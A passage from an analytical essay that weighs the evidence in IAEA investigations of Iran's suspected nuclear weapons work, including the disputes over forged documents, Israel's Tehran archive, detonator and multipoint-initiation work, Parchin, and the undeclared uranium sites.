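- The alleged studies documentation consisted of correspondence, reports, presentation slides, videos and engineering drawings. Most of the detail about the AMAD Plan came from it. The agency was struck by the way the parts interconnected and by routine letters of the kind that a working program generates.

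- More than ten other member states supplied information, including purchasing records, the travel of people said to be involved, financial records, and papers on health and safety. Some of this covered activities that do not appear in the alleged studies documentation. Because the agency did not name the states, outsiders cannot tell how many of them had sources of their own and how many were passing on an ally's intelligence.

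- Interviews gave inspectors a way to question people directly. They spoke to several individuals who had been involved in relevant activities in Iran, and in 2007 to a leading figure in the clandestine supply network. He told them that Iran had received design information for a nuclear explosive. A smuggler may have his own reasons to talk, but he was not one of the governments accusing Iran.

- Open literature and satellite images were material that anyone could check. Researchers at Iranian universities had published on the movement of neutrons through materials and on the modelling of explosions. The agency noted that reactor physicists and designers of conventional weapons commonly do such studies, so the papers show ability more than purpose.

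The IAEA judged this information to be "overall, credible", mainly because the technical content, the people and organizations, and the dates agreed across the sources. In 2012, the physicist Christopher Hobbs called the reliability of the information a key source of contention, because so much of it was covert intelligence. He thought the agency had stressed its many sources to answer that objection.

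Consistency is good evidence if the sources are independent. It would prove much less if two governments had the same informant, or if a forger had read the other documents first. The word "overall" means that the agency was vouching for the information as a whole, so some of its pages could still be wrong or false.

### Iran's reply and the forgery dispute

In its 117-page reply of May 2008, Iran objected mainly to the form and format of the agency's documents. It pointed out that they were electronic files, which someone could have manipulated or easily invented. It dismissed the material about a firing system for the missile payload as "an animation game".

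The names, places and organizations that Iran confirmed are weak evidence that the documents are authentic, because a competent forger would use real ones. Iran's concession at a meeting in Tehran the same month is more informative. According to the IAEA, Iran agreed that the information about the missile payload would, if true, amount to a program to develop a nuclear weapon. There was no real disagreement about what the papers meant, so the dispute was almost entirely about whether they were authentic. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Iran again dismissed the alleged studies in 2011 "because they do not exist in reality".

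#### Where the papers came from

The journalist Gareth Porter (2010), in *Iran Laptop Papers Showed the Wrong Missile Warhead*, pointed out that the public account of the documents' origin had changed. At first they were said to have come from a laptop. In another version, which appeared from October 2009, an Iranian spying for German intelligence had collected them. Heinonen, who had led the inquiry, said he had not tried to find out where they came from, because the suppliers of such documents want to protect their sources.

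A year later the IAEA reported that it had met several times with the member state concerned and questioned it about its forensic work and underlying sources. But the agency did not publish the answers, and no outsider has been able to trace the documents from an Iranian office to the agency's headquarters in Vienna.

#### The missile drawings

Porter's most specific argument was that, if the drawings of the redesigned re-entry vehicle were genuine, Iran was fitting its most important payload into a missile nose that it was already replacing. As Foreign Policy In Focus' *Whipping Wisps Into Storm Clouds* summarizes it, the drawings showed the plain cone of the North Korean missile that Iran had acquired in the 1990s. In mid-2004 Iran flight-tested a missile with a quite different nose. The missile specialist Mike Elleman told Porter that work on the new nose must have begun by 2002, according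 to Truthout's *Evidence of Iran Nuclear Weapons Program May Be Fraudulent*. The drawings were dated March and April 2003.

This is a serious objection, and the volume of the documentation doesn't resolve it. The objection assumes that the payload engineers knew about the new nose, but they might not have if Iran kept the two projects apart. Starting with a missile that already flew would also have made some sense. Neither explanation is fully satisfying, but secret programs do waste effort in this way.

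#### The Kimia Maadan letter

Another dispute concerned a one-page letter that an engineering firm sent to Kimia Maadan in May 2003. Porter wrote in *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (Common Dreams, 2009) that the letter itself had nothing to do with green salt, but that the copy a government gave the IAEA carried handwritten notes mentioning people named elsewhere in the alleged studies. Iran gave the agency what it said was evidence that an outsider had added the notes. An earlier Common Dreams article (2008) treated the letter as central to the argument over whether the documents were authentic.

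The later work on Gchine raises problems for both sides. If Iran falsified the company's records, there is little reason to trust its denials about Kimia Maadan. But in the institute's own timeline, the company was dissolved in December 2001, which is hard to reconcile with a letter addressed to it in May 2003, unless the name stayed in use.

The letter also shows that a thousand pages need not be all genuine or all forged. A government that wanted to strengthen a real but incomplete set of papers could add a few lines to an authentic letter. The IAEA argued that the material on Project 111 was too extensive and complex to be a likely forgery. That is a good reason to doubt that the material was invented wholesale, but it does much less to rule out tampering with a single page.

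#### Kelley's doubts

Robert Kelley, who inspected Iraq for the IAEA, told Democracy Now! (2014) that in 1995 someone tried to derail the agency's work there with forged documents that were "extremely good". His experience is a reason not to assume that technical detail proves a document genuine.

But Kelley accepted part of the case against Iran. In an interview with The Real News Network, he called the alleged studies "pretty well-sourced" and agreed that they pointed to a program Iran had run for a long time. He complained that the 2011 report contained little that was new, and that some of the new material was tainted.

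He objected in particular to a two-page paper about work on a neutron initiator, which the IAEA received in 2009. According to Kelley's *Nuclear Arms Charge Against Iran Is No Slam Dunk*, ElBaradei rejected it because it had no chain of custody, clear source, markings or date. Kelley added that it contained errors of style that a native Farsi speaker would not make, and that the author seemed to have typed it on an Arabic word processor. Global Issues' *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery* (2014) reports that ElBaradei recalled in his memoirs that the paper was among documents that came directly from Israel, and wrote of the earlier documents that "No one knew if any of this was real". Yukiya Amano, who succeeded ElBaradei, included a four-year program of neutron initiator work in the 2011 Annex. Writing for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Kelley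 criticized him for leaving out the earlier doubts. That criticism seems right, because a reader of the Annex couldn't have known that the agency's previous head had rejected the paper.

#### The burden of proof

Porter also complained that the IAEA had reversed the burden of proof by asking Iran to show that the documents were false when their suppliers had not shown that they were true. This would be a good objection in a criminal trial, but inspectors must decide how much assurance they can give, and a refusal to answer questions lowers it. Although Iran could not have proved that a paper had never existed, it could have let inspectors visit the workshops where, according to the documentation, engineers had made prototype parts. The IAEA knew that the workshops existed, and Iran refused access to them.

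The evidence available by 2015 suggests that Iran had run something like the AMAD Plan, that most of the earlier documentation was probably genuine, and that some later papers deserved much less trust. Kelley and the American intelligence agencies, two of the main witnesses, accepted that an early program had existed but disagreed with others about what came after it.

### The archive that Israel took from Tehran

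On 30 April 2018 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, announced that Israeli agents had removed a large collection of nuclear files from a warehouse in Tehran. The collection held about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on discs. Israeli officials thought the agents had taken about a fifth of what was there. The next day the IAEA (2018) restated its 2015 findings and declined to discuss the new material in public.

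Two groups outside government have given the fullest accounts. Albright's institute obtained documents from the media and from interviews with Israeli intelligence officials. It worked from Farsi originals where it could and hired a professional translator to check Israel's translations. A team from Harvard's Belfer Center went to Israel in January 2019 for a briefing. Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2019) report in *The Iran Nuclear Archive* that they saw copies of selected documents and photographs and a few originals. None of them read Farsi or was an expert in authentication, and they could not tell whether the archive also contained papers that would help Iran's case.

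The Belfer team still found the archive convincing because it was broad and detailed and agreed with what was already public. Iran called the idea that a government would leave such files in a random warehouse "laughably absurd". But the team's hosts described a hiding place that few officials knew about, with the files in shipping containers on trailers that could leave at once.

#### The program's aims

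The documents describe a budgeted plan to make five nuclear weapons and carry out an underground test. At least one indicates that a high-level committee approved the decision. It does not list the members, but at the time they included Mohammad Khatami, then president, and Hassan Rouhani, who later became president and negotiated with the West. According to Arnold and colleagues, the documents, if they are authentic, rule out two views that were possible to hold before 2018: that Iran had wanted only the option of a bomb, and that enthusiastic technicians had gone further than their leaders knew.

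Albright and colleagues agree that the aim was five warheads, but say that an actual test would have required a further decision. This difference matters little for the question of weaponization. A goal of building five missile warheads is not a hedge or a study of nuclear defence, and it gives the organization's detonators and neutron measurements a purpose that they lack on their own.

The timing of the decision remains odd. The Belfer team dates it to the late 1990s, when Iran had no working centrifuges to produce the uranium, and notes that most states commit only once the technology and material are nearly ready. One document assigned money for buying highly enriched uranium abroad, which may partly explain the timing. Iran was also getting help from the supply network and, according to Israeli officials, from more than a dozen foreign experts, which may be another part of the explanation.

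The plan was only partly separate from the civilian program. Documents and a video show that it had its own centrifuge effort, apparently outside the civilian authority's control. But the civilian authority took part in the plan as a whole, along with the Defence Ministry and the Revolutionary Guards. An investigator looking only for a self-contained military organization would have missed some of it.

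#### How far to trust it

Israel had an obvious interest in what the files would show. Netanyahu presented them shortly before President Trump announced that the United States would leave the nuclear deal. Israeli agents chose which binders to take, and officials chose which pages to show visitors. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, the Israelis were confident that their sample was representative because many of the documents covered the whole program. That is reasonable, but it is an assessment by the side that selected the documents.

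The documents can be checked to some extent. Israel gave everything it had taken to the IAEA, the United States, Britain and France, so their specialists could compare the public claims with the files. Albright, Heinonen and colleagues (2019) used the documents to identify a major, previously unrecognized AMAD site, and found that satellite images supported their reading. Israel and the United States had both known of a tunnel there but had not connected it to nuclear work. Satellite images can confirm that the tunnel exists, but not what it was meant to hold.

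Selection is a bigger worry than forgery. Tens of thousands of consistent pages, photographs and videos would be very difficult to invent, but someone could easily leave out a memo in which a minister rejected a proposal or one that showed a project had failed. The archive is therefore better evidence that Iran planned certain things than that it carried out every plan or did little else. It also contains little evidence about recent years, since the documents largely end in the mid-2000s.

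### Dividing the work in two

The archive added more to what was known about the halt than about any other subject. Albright and colleagues report that a technical committee of Project 110 held eight meetings in August and September 2003 to carry out new instructions from the minister of defence. Its members discussed how to split the work into "overt" and "covert" parts. One participant was Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who later headed the civilian nuclear authority.

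A man whom the minutes call Dr. Majid defined overt activities as those that "could be explained as part of something else". Another speaker said that neutron research had to be covert because no one could excuse it as defensive. An official from the Ministry of Defence assured the meeting that staff numbers would not fall.

The committee also considered whether a task would leave detectable traces of nuclear material. Inspectors had found particles of enriched uranium in Iran earlier that year, which had shown the risk. The planners intended to do work that left such traces after the rest, and they wanted it to be easy to move.

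These documents vary in quality. Albright's institute had only Israel's translation of the minutes, but it had a Farsi copy of the plan that followed, and its own translator checked the text. The covert work was meant to complete the existing timetable for building weapons. A third document, dated 25 October 2003, came from Netanyahu's presentation. In it, Fakhrizadeh wrote that the general aim was "to announce the closure of Project Amad" while special activities continued as the development of scientific know-how. Four days earlier, Iran had promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment.

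Albright and colleagues conclude that the 2007 American estimate was wrong and that the weapons program never fully stopped. Arnold and colleagues, who are more careful, say that the major activities stopped but a coordinated effort to fill technical gaps continued. Both accounts conflict with the IAEA's finding that the later activities were uncoordinated, but neither shows how much of the covert plan Iran carried out. Minutes of a meeting are evidence of what people intended in September 2003, but they can't show what a laboratory did in 2006.

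For the later years, Albright and colleagues cite the two-page neutron paper that ElBaradei had rejected, which they date to 2007. It fits the plan well because it proposes agreements with universities for some tasks, and mobile laboratories and trusted staff for others. But if ElBaradei's recollection is right, both the paper and the archive came through Israel. The match makes the paper more plausible than it was in 2009, but doesn't provide the independent confirmation it lacked then.

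The 2007 estimate left out research with commercial or conventional military uses, which accounts for part of the disagreement with it. If the plan is authentic, Iran's managers sorted their work by almost the same test and moved into the open whatever could be justified by such uses. An inspector who examined each open project separately would have found a credible civilian purpose, because the committee had chosen projects that had one.

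The connection between the projects would have been harder to hide. The plan called for two new university centres, one for applied physics and one for shock and explosion research. Neither would have any administrative link to Project 110, but the project's head would have a say in who supervised them.

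## Work with few other uses: detonators and multipoint initiation

Iran denied most of the allegations in the 2011 Annex, but it admitted developing two of the technologies, exploding bridgewire (EBW) detonators and multipoint initiation. It said it wanted both for civilian industry or conventional arms. Such uses exist, though the IAEA thought in 2011 that there were few. The agency therefore had to judge whether Iran's stated purpose was the real one.

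### EBW detonators

EBW detonators are safer to handle than ordinary types, and they act quickly and consistently enough that several can fire almost simultaneously. An implosion weapon needs both the safety and the simultaneity, while a mining company or an army may want only the safety.

The alleged studies documentation included papers on Iran's development of these detonators in 2002 and 2003. In 2011 the IAEA described them as safe alternatives to the type specified in a nuclear weapon design that had circulated in the clandestine supply network. The agency acknowledged that such detonators, and equipment for firing several of them together, had non-nuclear applications, "albeit few", but it was still concerned, particularly because Iran might use the detonators with a multipoint initiation system.

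Iran had acknowledged the detonators in 2008. It gave the agency a paper that two Iranian researchers had presented at a conference in 2005, a short undated specification, and a foreign document about a civilian use of detonators that fire together. The researchers published similar work abroad, although governments usually keep work on warhead components secret. But one of their affiliations was Malek Ashtar University, which Fakhrizadeh later headed. The foreign document showed only that someone had a civilian use for such detonators, and Iran had not said what its own use was.

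It did so at meetings in Tehran in the spring of 2014. An IAEA report quoted in The New Daily's *Iran addresses nuclear bomb allegations* (2014) called this the first technical exchange since 2008 on any of the possible military dimensions.

Iran's explanations included one based on safety. It said that its Ministry of Defence decided in December 2000 to develop better detonators to make certain work with conventional explosives safer. It also said that an industrial group connected to the ministry did the preliminary work, and that further work begun in 2002 succeeded. This account covers the right years and gives a sensible reason for choosing EBW detonators. It is harder to reconcile with Iran's 2008 statement that it had the technology before 2002, unless Iran was counting the preliminary work.

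The IAEA could check this explanation because accidents leave records. Accidents that prompted the decision should have happened before it and involved detonators. In May 2014 Iran supplied a list of five accidents. The IAEA found that they did not fit the dates and had nothing to do with the detonator program. In October 2015 Iran supplied six more and dated them all to the right period, but at least one did not appear to involve a detonator. Most of the second list may have been accurate. Still, if accidents had driven the decision, the ministry should have been able to name them the first time.

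Safety also doesn't explain why Iran needed detonators that fire simultaneously, because a safer detonator protects the people handling it whether or not it fires at the same time as others. Iran showed the agency a video of experiments that it linked to its aerospace industry, which might have explained the need. But the agency noted in its Final Assessment that Iran had not explained the activities it reportedly carried out between 2000 and 2003.

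Iran's other explanation did involve firing several detonators at once. Iran said that around 2007 its oil and gas industry had identified a need for them in cutting devices for deep boreholes, and it presented the results of a few tests. According to Iran, the industry suspended the requirement in 2008 because of the IAEA's strong interest in the detonators. Work resumed in 2013, on single detonators. The IAEA accepted that this application was "not inconsistent with specialized industry practices".

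However, a need that arose in 2007 cannot be the reason for work done in 2002. Iran's mission to the IAEA nevertheless told other member states, in its *Explanatory Note by the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2014), that Iran had proved it developed the detonators for oil and gas. The mission left out the safety program and said that "this issue is closed now".

The IAEA disagreed. It concluded in 2015 that Iran's EBW detonators "have characteristics relevant to a nuclear explosive device", while acknowledging that civilian and conventional military use of such detonators was growing. That conclusion is about the detonators themselves and leaves open what Iran wanted them for. The agency probably could not have concluded more from the evidence it had. Iran had shown that it could have had ordinary reasons for wanting the detonators, but it had not connected any of those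 reasons to the work the agency was asking about.

### The reported experiment of 2003

The dispute over Iran's multipoint initiation work was largely about the shape of the detonation wave. An implosion weapon needs a wave that closes in from all sides, while conventional munitions can use waves of other shapes.

A member state told the IAEA that Iran had obtained the design concept for such a system and used it in at least one large experiment in 2003. Instruments recorded how the detonation reached the inner surface of the hemispherical charge. The system's size matched the payload space in the Project 111 papers.

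The agency established independently that the design concept existed and which country it had come from. Governments with nuclear weapons told it that some known weapons used the concept. The member state was therefore describing a real weapons technology, but that doesn't show that Iran had tested it. In 2011 the agency's account of the experiment itself came from that one state. The agency later received other information about smaller experiments at various sites in Iran in the early 2000s.

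Critics also distrusted how the allegation emerged. According to Global Issues, a document on multipoint initiation surfaced in early 2008. That March, a source connected to a Western intelligence service was showing documents to *Jane's International Defence Review*, a military magazine. During the same months, the IAEA was presenting its evidence to Iran. The timing suggests that some government wanted to publicize the charge. This is a reason for caution, although governments leak genuine documents as well as false ones.

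Iran replied in May 2008 that it could not understand the subject and had carried out no activities of the type described.

Two member states also reported that after 2003 Iran had experimented with a scaled-down version of the same hemispherical system for non-nuclear applications. The agency thought this work could still help improve a weapon design. But by these states' account, Iran had found another use for the technology, even in the hemispherical geometry that mattered most.

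### The foreign expert and the nanodiamonds

In 2011 the IAEA reported "strong indications" that a foreign expert's work had helped Iran develop the initiation system and the instruments for monitoring it. A member state had told the agency that he spent much of his career on this technology in his country's nuclear weapons program. Dawn reported that the *Washington Post* had named him as Vyacheslav Danilenko.

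The agency confirmed through three routes, including Danilenko himself, that he was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. He and Iran both said he was there to help produce nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds made by detonating explosives. Manufacturers add them to lubricants and polish, according to Worldcrunch.

Porter (2011), in *IAEA's 'Soviet Nuclear Scientist' Never Worked on Weapons*, argued that this was true. Danilenko had worked at a Soviet nuclear weapons institute, but in a group that began research on making diamonds in 1960. He became a pioneer of the field, designed an explosion chamber for large-scale production of nanodiamonds, and from 1993 was a principal in a company that sold them. Iran had an ambitious nanotechnology program that included nanodiamonds. Porter thought that the unnamed member state had assumed that anyone at the institute built weapons, and that neither the IAEA nor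 Albright had checked.

Danilenko told RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, that he understood "absolutely nothing in nuclear physics" and that the agency's description of him was "black PR". He added that Iran would not have let him leave so freely if he had known its secrets. This is reasonable, but a consultant who was told little could also have left freely.

Porter was right that Danilenko was a real diamond specialist, but his claim that Danilenko had worked "solely" on nanodiamonds was weaker. In *Vyacheslav Danilenko*, a reply published by Albright's institute, Gorwitz pointed out that Danilenko spent almost thirty years at the weapons laboratory but had described working on diamond synthesis there only from 1960 to 1963. Danilenko had not revealed what else he did. His first published papers, in 1987 and 1989, were about detonation and the measurement of shock waves. Gorwitz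 inferred that Danilenko must at least have been exposed to weapons research, but acknowledged that public sources do not show how much he passed on to the Iranians.

Making nanodiamonds requires skill in compressing material with explosives and measuring the result, and a weapons designer needs similar skills. Danilenko could therefore have taught Iranians about nanodiamonds in good faith and still given them knowledge they could use in a weapon. He told the IAEA that he could not exclude this.

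#### Who hired him

The evidence about who hired Danilenko counts against Iran more than anything in his career does. Albright, Brannan and colleagues, also at the institute, report from IAEA documents that Danilenko was short of money when he wrote to the Iranian embassy in 1995 to offer his expertise in nanodiamonds. Seyed Abbas Shahmoradi, the head of the Physics Research Centre, answered and signed a contract with him. The work Iran had declared for the centre did not call for industrial diamonds. However, Shahmoradi also worked at Sharif University of Technology, so he may have had an academic reason for the contract.

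Albright, Brannan and colleagues add that every scientist they had studied who helped a secret nuclear program had first offered help of a more innocent kind. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cases don't show how many foreign specialists offer innocent help and never go further.

#### The matching instrument

According to Albright, the 2003 experiment also used a measuring technique that Danilenko had described in a co-authored paper more than a decade earlier. The IAEA found the details of the experiment consistent with his publications. This suggests that he was connected with the work, but the paper was public, so Iranian engineers could have learned the technique by reading it. Someone fabricating evidence of an experiment for the IAEA to find could have done the same.

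The agency seems to have become less sure of Danilenko's role. In 2011 it reported "strong indications" that his work had assisted Iran, but in the Final Assessment it wrote only that Iran "could have benefitted" from him. Kelley complained in *IAEA*, his critique of that assessment, that the agency had left out Danilenko's testimony that he designed his explosives chamber to make nanodiamonds. Since the agency was using the same design as evidence against Iran, it should have told readers about this testimony.

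### Iran's explanation of its multipoint work

In August and September 2015 Iran gave a much fuller account than it had in 2008. It said that a conventional military need for multipoint initiation had existed since the mid-1990s and it began putting the project into operation in 2007. Its engineers had developed a device called a ring wave generator to improve the performance of conventional munitions. Iran showed the agency examples, including several that engineers had filled with explosives and fired.

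Those devices were real and were good evidence that Iran had some conventional use for the technology. But the new account fits badly with Iran's claim in 2008 that it did not understand the subject. Iran could answer that its 2008 claim covered only the hemispherical system in the document. Even so, a country that had been interested in multipoint initiation for more than ten years should have recognized what the document was about.

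Iran's account of the testing was also thin. It said that it had fired the ring wave generator to see how well it performed, without ever defining a specification for how it should function, and had made only limited measurements. A munitions workshop might well proceed this way if it only needed to know whether a munition worked better. An implosion weapon would require careful measurement, because an uneven wave could spoil it. If Iran's description was accurate, the generator was probably not part of a weapon project, but that wouldn't explain the heavily instrumented experiment reported from 2003.

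Iran said that it had worked with flat and cylindrical waves for conventional purposes, though it did not specify the military purpose of the cylindrical work. It again denied any work with spherical or hemispherical waves, the geometry that a nuclear weapon needs and that the allegation concerned. Because Iran claimed no purpose for such work, the agency had no explanation to test and was left with only the member states' information and Iran's denial.

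In the Final Assessment, the IAEA judged that Iran's multipoint technology, like its detonators, had features that would matter in a nuclear weapon but also had "a small number of alternative applications". The agency revised its description of where the 2003 experiment had taken place, which suggests that it still believed the report of it. Kelley did not believe the report and criticized the agency for failing to visit the site.

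### How to test a stated purpose

In both cases, the IAEA compared the facts with what it would expect if Iran's explanation were true. It relied mainly on four kinds of fact.

Timing was the most decisive consideration, because a need that arose later can't explain earlier work. It ruled out the oil and gas explanation for the 2002 detonators, whether or not Iranian wells needed them in 2007. But timing can only rule explanations out. The safety program's dates fit, and it still might not have been the real reason.

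The specification shows what performance the engineers were trying to reach. If they specified a capability that the stated purpose does not need, they probably had another purpose, perhaps in addition to the stated one. Safety was a doubtful reason for firing detonators together because it did not require that capability. The agency had a harder time applying this test to the ring wave generator because Iran said that no specification existed. That may have been true, but it left the agency with nothing to compare with the stated purpose.

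The customer matters because organizations usually buy what they need. An oil company has an obvious use for borehole equipment, but a defence research centre's decision to hire a diamond expert needs explaining. This evidence is weaker in a country like Iran, where defence bodies, universities and industry shared staff and money.

The IAEA said in 2011 that EBW detonators worried it particularly because they might be used with multipoint initiation. The Washington think tank FDD (2019) later used the archive that Israel took from Tehran to describe an AMAD site near the village of Sanjarian that made explosive parts for a multipoint system and was also a centre for testing EBW detonators. If the documents are genuine, AMAD was developing the two technologies together as part of a project to build five warheads. That is better evidence of purpose than anything the IAEA published in 2015,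 although it depends on files that Israel selected.

Kelley thought the two allegations fit together poorly. The agency had emphasized Iran's ability to fire several detonators at the same time, but a multipoint system spreads the detonation itself, which makes that ability much less necessary. His criticism of the agency's reasoning is fair, but the allegations are still connected, because a designer would still want a safe and reliable detonator to start the system.

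#### One item or the whole system

Iran and the agency also disagreed about whether to use this last comparison. In August 2014 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said the agency would need to integrate all the outstanding issues, including the detonators, and assess "the system as a whole". Iran objected that the two sides had agreed to proceed step by step. It added that nobody had authenticated the documents behind the allegations, so there was no "system" to assess.

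Iran's complaint has some merit. If no single answer can ever close an issue, a government gains little by answering. The reasoning may also be circular, since a match with another project is weak evidence if that project is itself only alleged. But an agency that closed each issue separately would be easy to mislead, as the archive's minutes on "overt" and "covert" work suggest, if they are authentic. In *Taleghan 2*, the Institute for Science and International Security faced the same problem when assessing later work at the Parchin military complex. It noted that making multipoint systems, or the explosives for them, also has non-nuclear military uses, and concluded that only "context and intention" could distinguish such uses from a cover story.

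A sensible compromise would be to close an issue once the state's explanation passes the checks on timing, specification and customer, and to reopen it only if new evidence connects it to something else. By that standard, the detonator issue should have stayed open in 2014, because Iran's explanation for the early work had not passed those checks.

### When a component becomes common

In 2011 the IAEA wrote that there were few non-nuclear uses for detonators like EBWs. In 2015 it wrote of "a growing use". Kelley thought the agency was retreating from a claim that had been wrong from the start. He pointed out that the market had been expanding since the 1940s, and that commercial firms had made millions of EBW detonators, none of which had gone into a nuclear weapon as far as he knew. In an earlier article by Jenkins on the foreign-policy site LobeLog, Kelley said it was "odd" to treat the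 detonators as a sign of a weapons program, because they were standard in mining and in "virtually all conventional military applications".

Suppose that every country building an implosion weapon develops such detonators. If only one in twenty comparable countries without a weapons program also develops them, finding them in a country multiplies the odds that it has a weapons program by 20. If half of those countries do, finding them only doubles the odds. The detonators are just as useful in a bomb in the second case, but they are much weaker evidence of a weapons program.

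Kelley was probably right that the agency underestimated the market for detonators. His argument is weaker against what the agency said in the same sentence about equipment for firing several detonators together with great precision. Fewer buyers need such equipment, so it can remain a useful indicator of weapons work after detonators have become ordinary.

Work done in 2002 also has to be judged by how common such work was that year in countries with industries like Iran's. Growth in civilian use since then doesn't make the earlier work less suspicious, but it does make a new discovery of the same detonators weaker evidence of weapons work. Multipoint initiation has lost less of its value as evidence because, in the agency's judgment, it still had only a small number of other applications in 2015.

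## Physical traces: Parchin and the undeclared sites

Inspectors can collect physical traces in person, so these seem less open to dispute than documents, which can be forged, or detonators, for which a government can often cite another use. But inspectors are best at finding uranium, and a team can do much of the work on a weapon without any. The IAEA spent years trying to examine one building at Parchin, a military complex southeast of Tehran, and never established what had happened inside. It learned much more from a later inquiry into sites where uranium had been present.

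### Hydrodynamic experiments

Designers use hydrodynamic experiments to find out whether an implosion design that works in a computer model also works in practice. The experiments are called hydrodynamic because material under an explosive shock flows and mixes like a fluid. Designers measure how evenly the explosives compress a substitute core. The substitute can't sustain a chain reaction, so they can test the explosive part of a weapon without causing a nuclear explosion.

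In the 2011 Annex, the IAEA called experiments that combine high explosives with nuclear material, or with a substitute for it, "strong indicators of possible weapon development". Armies often fire explosives at metal, for instance to develop armour-piercing charges, with instruments that can also serve nuclear weapons work. But they have much less need for a model of a bomb's core, which makes the combination suspicious. Member states told the agency that Iran had made such models, though the agency said their end use was unclear.

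Using a substitute for uranium also makes the experiment harder to detect afterwards, because a test with uranium scatters particles that inspectors may find years later. The IAEA pointed out that a substitute, or a closed chamber around the explosion, could keep nuclear material from contaminating the site. Without that contamination, inspectors have to look for explosive residue, the chamber and its instruments, and buildings designed to withstand a blast. Hydrodynamic experiments therefore rate high on exclusivity but low on observability.

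### Parchin

In the early 2000s a member state told the IAEA that Iran was testing high explosives at Parchin, possibly together with nuclear material. Iran let inspectors visit twice in 2005. The agency had picked areas of interest from the satellite images it had at the time, and none included the building that later became the centre of the dispute. The inspectors found nothing relevant, but Parchin is a large site, and this showed very little about the buildings they had not entered.

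By 2011 the agency was interested in a building at Parchin. According to member states, Iran had installed a large explosives chamber there in 2000, constructed the building around it, and used the building until late 2003. Commercial satellite images were consistent with this account and also showed a bank of earth between the building and its neighbour, which suggested that someone expected explosions. The agency used other evidence, including a publication by Danilenko, the nanodiamond specialist, to confirm when the chamber was built and some of its design. It judged that the chamber would suit the kind of experiment it suspected.

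Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, doubted that the chamber had anything to do with a bomb. He argued that weapons designers don't need a container for such tests, because they can fire the charges in the open or underground. The agency's later findings partly support this argument, since it now believes Iran carried out large outdoor tests at another site in 2003. A chamber could still have been useful for smaller tests, or for tests that would otherwise have left traces. Danilenko's testimony about nanodiamonds doesn't explain the chamber, because Iran did not claim to have made any in the building.

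#### The work on the site

The IAEA first asked to see the building in February 2012, and Iran did not let the agency in until September 2015. In the meantime, according to the IAEA, satellite images appeared to show workers shrouding the building, replacing or refurbishing its outer walls and replacing part of the roof. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building. Workers also demolished five other buildings or structures nearby and scraped and landscaped the ground over a wide area.

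It is suspicious that so much of this work followed a request for access, though military sites do get renovated. Kelley reasonably objected to the idea that Iran was removing evidence. Uranium is very hard to clean up, and hosing down a contaminated building would wash particles into the ground outside, where inspectors could look for them. This is a good argument against an attempt to hide uranium, but a weaker one if the experimenters had used substitutes for it, because Iran would then have been more concerned about the chamber, its fittings and any marks they had left on the building.

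#### Who took the samples

Under the Road-map of July 2015, Iran and the agency made a separate, confidential arrangement for Parchin. A draft leaked to the press in August appeared to let Iranians collect the samples themselves. Critics of the nuclear deal complained that Iran would be investigating itself. After the visit, Amano confirmed that Iranians had taken part in swiping the surfaces, but said the agency had monitored the work and was responsible for it. An Iranian spokesman said inspectors had not been present.

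The agency wrote in its Final Assessment that it had ensured the samples came from the right location and had kept custody of them, but it did not mention who had taken them. Who took them may matter less than the critics thought if inspectors choose the spots, watch the swiping and take charge of the samples. But someone watching through a camera would find it hard to tell whether a wipe was thorough.

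The sample results did not support Iran's story, which suggests that Iran did not add anything to the samples to make them fit it. The results don't rule out that the Iranians wiped lightly to avoid picking up something else.

#### What the visit found

Amano and the agency's head of safeguards entered the building on 20 September 2015. They saw no chamber or associated equipment, but they saw signs of recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section, and a ventilation system that looked incomplete.

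Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. If so, the samples should have contained traces of explosive compounds or their ingredients, but the agency found none that would indicate long-term storage. It did find two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed. In a footnote, it judged that two particles were too few to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material. That seems right, since a visitor could have carried two particles in from another site on boots or clothing.

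In October, Iran disputed the satellite evidence with its own aerial photograph. The agency then acquired more images from several sources, and these again indicated that a large cylinder had been at the site in the summer of 2000.

The agency concluded that its information did not support Iran's statements about the building's purpose. It also concluded that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to verify what had happened there. The second conclusion slightly weakens the first, because a refurbishment thorough enough to remove signs of explosive tests might also have removed traces of stored chemicals.

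The images of the cylinder are a better reason to doubt Iran's account, but they do not show what the cylinder was for. The agency did not claim to have established that Iran carried out hydrodynamic experiments at Parchin.

### Uranium at three undeclared sites

In 2019 the IAEA asked Iran about four places where it suspected undeclared nuclear work. At one of them, Lavisan-Shian, Iran had cleared the ground so thoroughly that the agency saw no point in sampling it again. Inspectors took samples at the other three, starting with Turquzabad, a warehouse area in Tehran, in February 2019. Iran refused access to Varamin and Marivan in January 2020 but allowed it that summer under international pressure, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *The IAEA's Latest Iran NPT Safeguards Report*. The IAEA (2025) reported that samples from all three places contained uranium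 particles "of anthropogenic origin", meaning that people had processed the uranium in some way.

The agency gave its fullest account of the sites in a report of 31 May 2025. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) go through it site by site and strongly criticize Iran in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. Iran answered three days later in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

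| Site | The IAEA's account | Iran's account | Status in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varamin | A pilot plant for uranium conversion until 2003 | A plant for extracting sodium sulphate, which closed in 2004 | Unresolved |
| Turquzabad | A store for nuclear material or contaminated equipment, 2009 to 2018 | Ordinary warehouses and a scrap yard | Unresolved |
| Marivan | A site for testing implosion systems in 2003 | A former mine, later a place for disposing of old munitions | No longer outstanding, but not "resolved" |

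#### Varamin

The agency believes the Physics Research Centre set up the Varamin plant in 1997, before the AMAD Plan took over the centre's work. Uranium conversion is a step in making both reactor fuel and bomb material, so the equipment would not have shown which purpose the plant served. Iran dismantled the plant in late 2003 and 2004. According to the agency, staff sorted the equipment by how contaminated it was and whether they considered it essential, then shipped it away in containers. They would have had little reason to separate out the essential items if they were abandoning the project for good.

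Inspectors found no trace of sodium sulphate at Varamin. Iran replied that this did not rule out its extraction there. Iran may be right, because sodium sulphate dissolves in water and 16 years had passed. But extracting sodium sulphate would not explain the uranium.

#### Turquzabad

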